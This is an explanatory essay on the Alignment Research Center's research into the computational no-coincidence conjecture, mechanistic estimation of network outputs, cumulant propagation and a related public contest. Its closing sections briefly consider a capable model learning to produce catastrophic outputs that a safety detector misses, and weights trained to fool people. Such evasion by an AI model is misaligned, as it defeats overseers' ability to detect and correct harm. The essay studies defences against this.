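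- With no explanation, each of the 256 inputs contributes one bit of surprise, for a total of 256.
- An "or" gate outputs "true" on three quarters of random inputs. Noticing that the last gate is an "or" costs 1 bit and leaves about 106, for a total of 107.25.
- The "not" gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, which makes the halves tend to disagree. Including this pattern costs 16 bits in all and leaves about 91, for a total of 107.17.
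- Every "and" in the top half also faces an "or" in the bottom half, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top, and "A or not-A" is always true. This costs 23 bits and leaves none.

The last explanation amounts to a proof, but the earlier ones also earn credit on the scale. The scale can therefore be used where no proof is available, as with a cryptographic hash function, whose output we can only treat as random.

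### Gowers's principle and ARC's conjecture

None of this shows that good explanations exist. ARC's reason for expecting them comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposes a "no-coincidence principle" in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). The principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925… and so falls within a million-millionth of a whole number. Number theory explains this with a series for e^(π√163) that begins with the whole number 640320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms. Gowers would also expect an explanation if the decimal expansion of π had only finitely many 7s.

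The principle is informal, and a "reason" need not be a proof. Eric Neyman gives a formal version for Boolean circuits in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates can all run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads C together with an advice string π (here a string of extra information, not the number) and meets two conditions:

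- For every C that satisfies P, there is an advice string of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The case n = 10 shows why P would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, about a million. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of their outputs has a 2⁻¹⁰ chance of ending in ten zeros too. We would then expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, the chance of getting none is about e^(−2ⁿ).

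The argument needs a somewhat larger n than this, because there are so many circuits. Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 10 that allows more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ circuits, so some would satisfy P by luck. For n = 20, the chance that a random circuit satisfies P falls to about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, while there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so we wouldn't expect any to satisfy it by luck. Yet some circuits satisfy P, such as the one that flips every bit. Its structure is obvious, and the conjecture is that every circuit satisfying P has some structure that a short advice string can convey.

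ARC had tried simpler versions first. One was about circuits that have a single output bit and always output 1. It failed partly because random circuits with one output bit don't behave like random functions. Under some natural distributions most of them compute a constant, so it isn't surprising when one always outputs 1. The verifier could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it saw only 1s. The next version used circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works for these, since an all-zero output may be too rare to find, but random circuits still didn't behave like random functions.

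Reversible gates solve this problem because they can't discard information, but the choice of gates still matters. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, a standard reversible gate, always maps all zeros to all zeros. No such circuit satisfies P, so the conjecture would be trivially true for these circuits. In the same discussion, ARC describes an even earlier version of the conjecture, about graphs with far too many triangles. That version is provably true, but ARC found the reason uninteresting because the setting was too simple.

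### Why 99% and not 100%

Deciding whether a circuit satisfies P is coNP-hard. The proof converts any formula on n bits into a reversible circuit whose input is three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The circuit leaves its input unchanged if x satisfies the formula, and flips every bit of z if not. An input with z = 0 then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when x satisfies the formula, so P holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

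Suppose the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks P, whatever the advice. Any accepted advice string would then be a short, checkable proof that the circuit has P, and every problem in coNP would have such proofs. This would mean that NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a verifier that makes no mistakes exists.

Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes the task much easier, because the verifier only has to recognise structure that might lead to P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The expected number of hits is one, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier can accept every such circuit, including the majority that lack P, because random circuits almost never have this form. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, says in the discussion that the verifier doesn't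 have to interpret the advice as a proof.

The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption about how problems translate into one another, the conjecture implies the same statement for any fixed percentage below 100, though the verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Neyman replied that if the running time grew only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/error, one could make the error smaller than a single circuit's share of the total. The verifier would then never be wrong, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. He thought it unlikely that anyone could show this easily.

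### Obfuscated circuits

Obfuscation seems to provide a counterexample. Someone could take a circuit that satisfies P for a simple reason, such as one that flips every bit, and obfuscate it so that nobody can efficiently recover the reason.

But the conjecture requires only that an advice string exist, and whoever obfuscated the circuit could supply one. It would contain the original circuit, the random bits used in the obfuscation, and the explanation of why the original satisfies P. The verifier would repeat the obfuscation, confirm that the result is C, and check the explanation. Few random circuits would pass this test by accident, because few of them are obfuscated versions of something smaller. This works only if the verifier can be sure that the obfuscation preserves what the circuit computes.

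It stops working for a circuit that nobody made from something simpler. One commenter asked about a circuit drawn at random from all those that satisfy P. Someone could find one by generating random circuits until one satisfied P, but the record of that search wouldn't explain why that circuit satisfies P. Neyman answered that ARC had tried this with small circuits, and that the structure was obvious on inspection. He acknowledged that the question remains open for large circuits.

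A rough calculation suggests why the structure was obvious. A circuit satisfies P if a single bit starts and finishes among the last n positions, passes through every layer without mixing with the others, and is flipped an odd number of times. If that bit starts as 0, it ends as 1, so the output can't end in n zeros. For n = 10 and Neyman's random circuits, the chance of this is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁷, compared with 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for satisfying P by luck. A typical circuit with P is therefore much more likely to satisfy it for a simple reason than by luck. However, the conjecture covers every circuit with P, including any atypical ones whose structure is real but takes too long to describe.

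Trained networks are closer to these circuits than to obfuscated ones, because the record left by training doesn't contain a simpler program whose behaviour someone has already explained. Even when an advice string exists, it only helps a defender who can find it.

### Random neural networks

Reversible circuits don't look much like neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when networks with random weights could replace the circuits in the conjecture. The networks' outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent, because otherwise the property P might not be rare.

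They consider networks whose weights come from a normal distribution, scaled so that the values entering each layer keep a variance of 1. Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation between the values they produce at some unit. If σ is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies, then in a very wide network the correlation one layer later is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

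where E means the average, z is a standard normal variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two of them with correlation k. Applying C repeatedly gives the correlation at any depth. When k = 0, z₁ and z₂ are independent, so C(0) = E[σ(z)]²/E[σ(z)²]. Uncorrelated values therefore stay uncorrelated only if σ averages zero over the normal distribution. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that this condition is enough: for any nonlinear σ with zero mean, the correlation between two inputs shrinks exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. If the mean isn't zero, the correlation never dies away.

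ReLU fails the test. Its average is 1/√(2π), about 0.4, and the average of its square is 1/2, so C(0) = 1/π. Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have correlations of about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after the next three layers, and the limit is 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output whatever the input. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes the mean zero, and a correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 and 0.36 over the next two layers. The function tanh passes without adjustment because it is symmetric about zero. (Aaronson gives the shift as 1/√π in his 2025 talk and says that the usual sigmoid passes. The paper's constant is the correct one, and the standard sigmoid, which averages 1/2, fails.)

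Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks of width n and depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that no input made of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. As printed, the inputs have n entries, which can't be right. There would be 2ⁿ inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so about 37% of networks would have the property. No verifier could accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. In Aaronson's talk the inputs have 2n entries, which gives about 2ⁿ expected all-negative outputs and makes the property rare.

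The theorem is seriously limited because it relies on an approximation for wide networks. The width must generally grow exponentially with the depth, so doubling the depth means roughly squaring the width. Even then, the remaining dependence between outputs is only polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. This guarantee is too weak to establish odds like e^(−2ⁿ), which depend on all the outputs together. The theorem also covers only untrained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson have made the question meaningful for random networks, but they take no position on the answer.

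### Reasons that nobody can write down

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network has the surprising property of predicting its training data far better than a random network would. ARC wants to explain all of this performance, not just the parts that people can understand, and to use the explanation for tasks such as estimating the risk of very rare failures. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it might "lose faith" in the idea that networks are explainable in this sense, and change direction.

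Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a circuit or network with such an unlikely property may by default have it for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". According to Neyman, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

Another critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. ARC answered that most such facts aren't surprising enough to need an explanation. For example, 10 bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance. P, by contrast, is so unlikely that it shouldn't occur by chance in any circuit of reasonable size.

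This answer addresses the possibility that a circuit has P by luck, but it doesn't really address Aaronson's worry. The e^(−2ⁿ) estimate is good evidence that a large circuit with P doesn't behave like a random permutation, but it doesn't show that anyone could describe the difference in a string of polynomial length. Gowers's examples don't settle this either, because they come from mathematics that people find natural, while ARC's conjecture has to hold for every circuit. Gowers restricts a closely related principle, that surprising statements are true only if they are true for a reason, to sufficiently natural statements. ARC's experiments are more direct evidence, but they cover only small circuits and, as the calculation above suggests, mostly typical ones.

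As of December 2026, the conjecture is open, and there are good reasons to expect that nobody will prove or refute it outright. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, provided that fewer than 1% of random circuits satisfy P. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A less ambitious refutation could rely on a standard cryptographic assumption, and it would still count heavily against ARC's view. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that satisfy P by luck. ARC considers it more realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

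## Can behaviour be predicted from the weights without running the network?

ARC wants to use explanations to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and count how often it does. ARC is trying to do at least as well by reasoning from the weights, an approach it calls mechanistic estimation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of the possible gain. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing this happen once would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million runs in all. The independence has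 to be established from the structure, because three million runs would almost certainly look the same if the true chance of all three were 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that mechanistic estimates never have to be worse than sampling. For every architecture, there should be an estimator that takes a network's weights, an advice string and a tolerance ε, and estimates the network's average output. For every setting of the weights, some advice string, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, should make the estimator meet three conditions:

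- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

For example, if ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

So far, nothing stops the advice from containing the average output. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into two parts, c and x. The advice may depend on the weights but not on c. The estimator receives a random c and must estimate the average output over all x, with an error that is small on average over c. A long c has too many possible values for the advice to list an answer for each. ARC doesn't require accuracy on every c, because c could encode a program, and the advice would contain nothing about how that program works.

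Ordinary sampling meets the first two conditions without any advice, so the principle adds something only through the third, that the estimate be mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate follows from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the advice supports an estimate of 0 for the average output, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to expect 1 from the other inputs. It may run the network, even on randomly chosen inputs, but it may not generalise from the results. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer applies the same rule to every component of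 a network and to any combination of components. Otherwise, a component that behaved well only on the tested inputs could mislead the estimator.

To explain why such an estimator should match sampling, ARC considers a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits. By a simple argument, the circuit should output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. The difference would be too large to be chance if all 100 bits mattered, so the circuit should have some structure that the advice can describe. Perhaps different gates reuse the same inputs. Or perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains the 49% in that case, but the advice can list the ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator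 would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC's general claim is only that it matches sampling.

The principle guarantees little about rare failures. If a failure has probability p, the variance is about p, so the permitted squared error is about ε²p. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below ε². An estimator given the time for 10,000 runs could therefore ignore any failure rarer than one in 10,000. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, as in the example of the three conditions. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the principle.

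ARC also looked for a formal property that could stand in for "mechanistic", partly because AI systems are much better at working towards precisely defined goals. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N for N samples, so adding it up over every N gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to make the corresponding sum finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026) that this conjecture is very likely false, because an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related one. They had verified the counterexample in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The property was already an imperfect substitute for "mechanistic", since some refined sampling methods have it too. They say the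 counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle and only slightly lowers their confidence in it. But the third condition still has no definition, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle in general.

### Carrying a distribution through the network

ARC's most successful method for neural networks is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in an appendix to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). It carries an approximate description of the whole input distribution from layer to layer, instead of running individual inputs through the network.

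The description is a list of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply the method to MLPs with random weights:

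1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. All their other cumulants are zero.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weight matrix. Each new mean is a weighted sum of the old means, each new covariance is a weighted sum of the old covariances, and so on. This step adds no error.
3. Pass them through the activation function. The algorithm approximates the function by the polynomial that fits it best under a normal distribution with the unit's estimated mean and variance. It then computes the new cumulants from the old ones and leaves out terms that should be small.
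4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then apply the last weight matrix and return the means.

The errors enter at step 3. Take two ReLU units whose inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The covariance of their outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

Two different units in a random layer of width n typically have a correlation of around 1/√n, or 1/16 for n = 256. At that correlation, the first two terms give the covariance to within 0.001%. But a unit's correlation with itself is 1, so these terms miss about 3% of its variance, however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore treat variances, and other cumulants in which a unit appears more than once, more exactly. Without this and one other adjustment, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

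With both adjustments, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error that falls as 1/nᴷ. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε² operations when ε is no larger than about 1/n, which saves a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, and it bounds the error averaged over random weights.

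They tested the algorithms on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four, the algorithms outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight, they became worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise them for hardware.

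The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many operations, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. It did better than every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

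ARC has also found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on random problems outside neural networks. One example, from *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), is estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3SAT formula. This doesn't conflict with the NP-hardness of 3SAT, which is about getting an exact answer for every formula.

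### The contest

For a network with L hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, so deeper networks need to be wider. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a public contest to find better methods (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate their average outputs with a limited number of operations. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling.

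In Phase 1, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of contestants' published methods, reports that tracking only means and covariances gave about forty times the mean squared error of plain sampling. It also reports one contestant's finding that the gain from ARC's third-order algorithm fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the fourth-order algorithm ran out of memory.

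However, several of the successful sampling methods also relied on the weights. They used a quick approximate calculation to find units that would almost always be on or almost always off, simplified the network accordingly, and concentrated the sampling on the remaining units. Phase 1 is therefore evidence against ARC's current algorithms for deep networks, but it doesn't show that black-box access is as good as having the weights.

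The organisers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026), by a contestant then ranked about tenth, reports that cumulant methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on the contest's score, which combines error and computation. This fits the conjecture about depth, since the ratio of depth to width was 1/64, the same as in ARC's own four-layer tests, compared with 1/8 in Phase 1. However, 504aldo's estimator uses some constants fitted to eight example networks, as well as the weights of the network in question. The scores also come from the public leaderboard, whereas AIcrowd awards the prizes based on a re-run on unseen networks.

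### Finding the advice for a trained network

Predicting the behaviour of the networks discussed so far required no advice, because their weights were random. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests that advice could indicate which cumulants to track, and that each training step could update this advice. ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The update rule would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

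The matching sampling principle requires only that good advice exists, but ARC's "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and produces the advice. It may take at most a constant factor longer than training, and the estimates made with its advice must be accurate on average over training runs. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total computation would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

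Watching the training is also ARC's answer to obfuscation. Winer accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, because someone could have obfuscated them. An explaining algorithm could instead record the structure as it forms during training. The estimator doesn't have to be able to check this record. For example, if the training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck, the explaining algorithm can report this but may have no short way to prove it.

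Neyman's question about whether a short digest could replace the whole training record is closely related. "Train and explain" would provide such a digest for one purpose, estimating averages that one could also estimate by sampling. In Aaronson's possible counterexample, the trained model is bˣ mod N and the property we want is cˣ mod N. ARC claims only to match what running the model would reveal, and nobody knows how to estimate cˣ mod N by running a model that contains only bˣ mod N, so the example doesn't contradict ARC's principle. But it suggests that even if a short digest exists, someone who watched the whole training process might be unable to compute it.

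ARC has only partial results for trained networks. In 2025, it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights, but it had not solved even that case. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

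### Would good estimates make AI safer?

ARC hopes to estimate a model's probability of causing a catastrophe and then train the model to reduce that estimate. This might correct failures that never occur in the training examples, which ordinary training can't do. Wu and colleagues have shown on a very small scale that training on mechanistic estimates is possible, by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. Their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

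David Matolcsi published a discussion of obstacles to ARC's agenda in 2025, before most of the work on matching sampling. Winer says it omits much of what ARC now considers central, but he also describes large gaps in the current plan, including that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to turn a network's structure into useful advice. He says that good toy examples would be a huge step forward and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

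ARC's theory also assumes that inputs come from a known distribution, but how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework cannot be calculated from the weights. Winer replies that it is safe to learn about the inputs by sampling, because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimised the world in that way. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary use, but it is weaker when people deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

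The most serious gap in ARC's plan is deciding what counts as a catastrophe. The plan needs a detector that classifies outputs, and a model more capable than the detector might learn to produce catastrophic outputs that it misses. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector fires would then understate the risk. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look safe for a different reason than usual. Winer writes that nobody has stated this idea as a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to say how it would work, and that it is mostly set aside for now. He considers the choice of what behaviour to reward the most neglected part of the agenda. These problems would remain even if the matching sampling principle held for every trained network.

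ARC's researchers and visitors spent about a person-year on the conjecture that OpenAI's model helped to refute. Hilton and colleagues now call this a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC, which Christiano returned to lead in 2026, has begun to put more work into concepts, writing and infrastructure, so that it is ready to use more capable systems on the technical problems.
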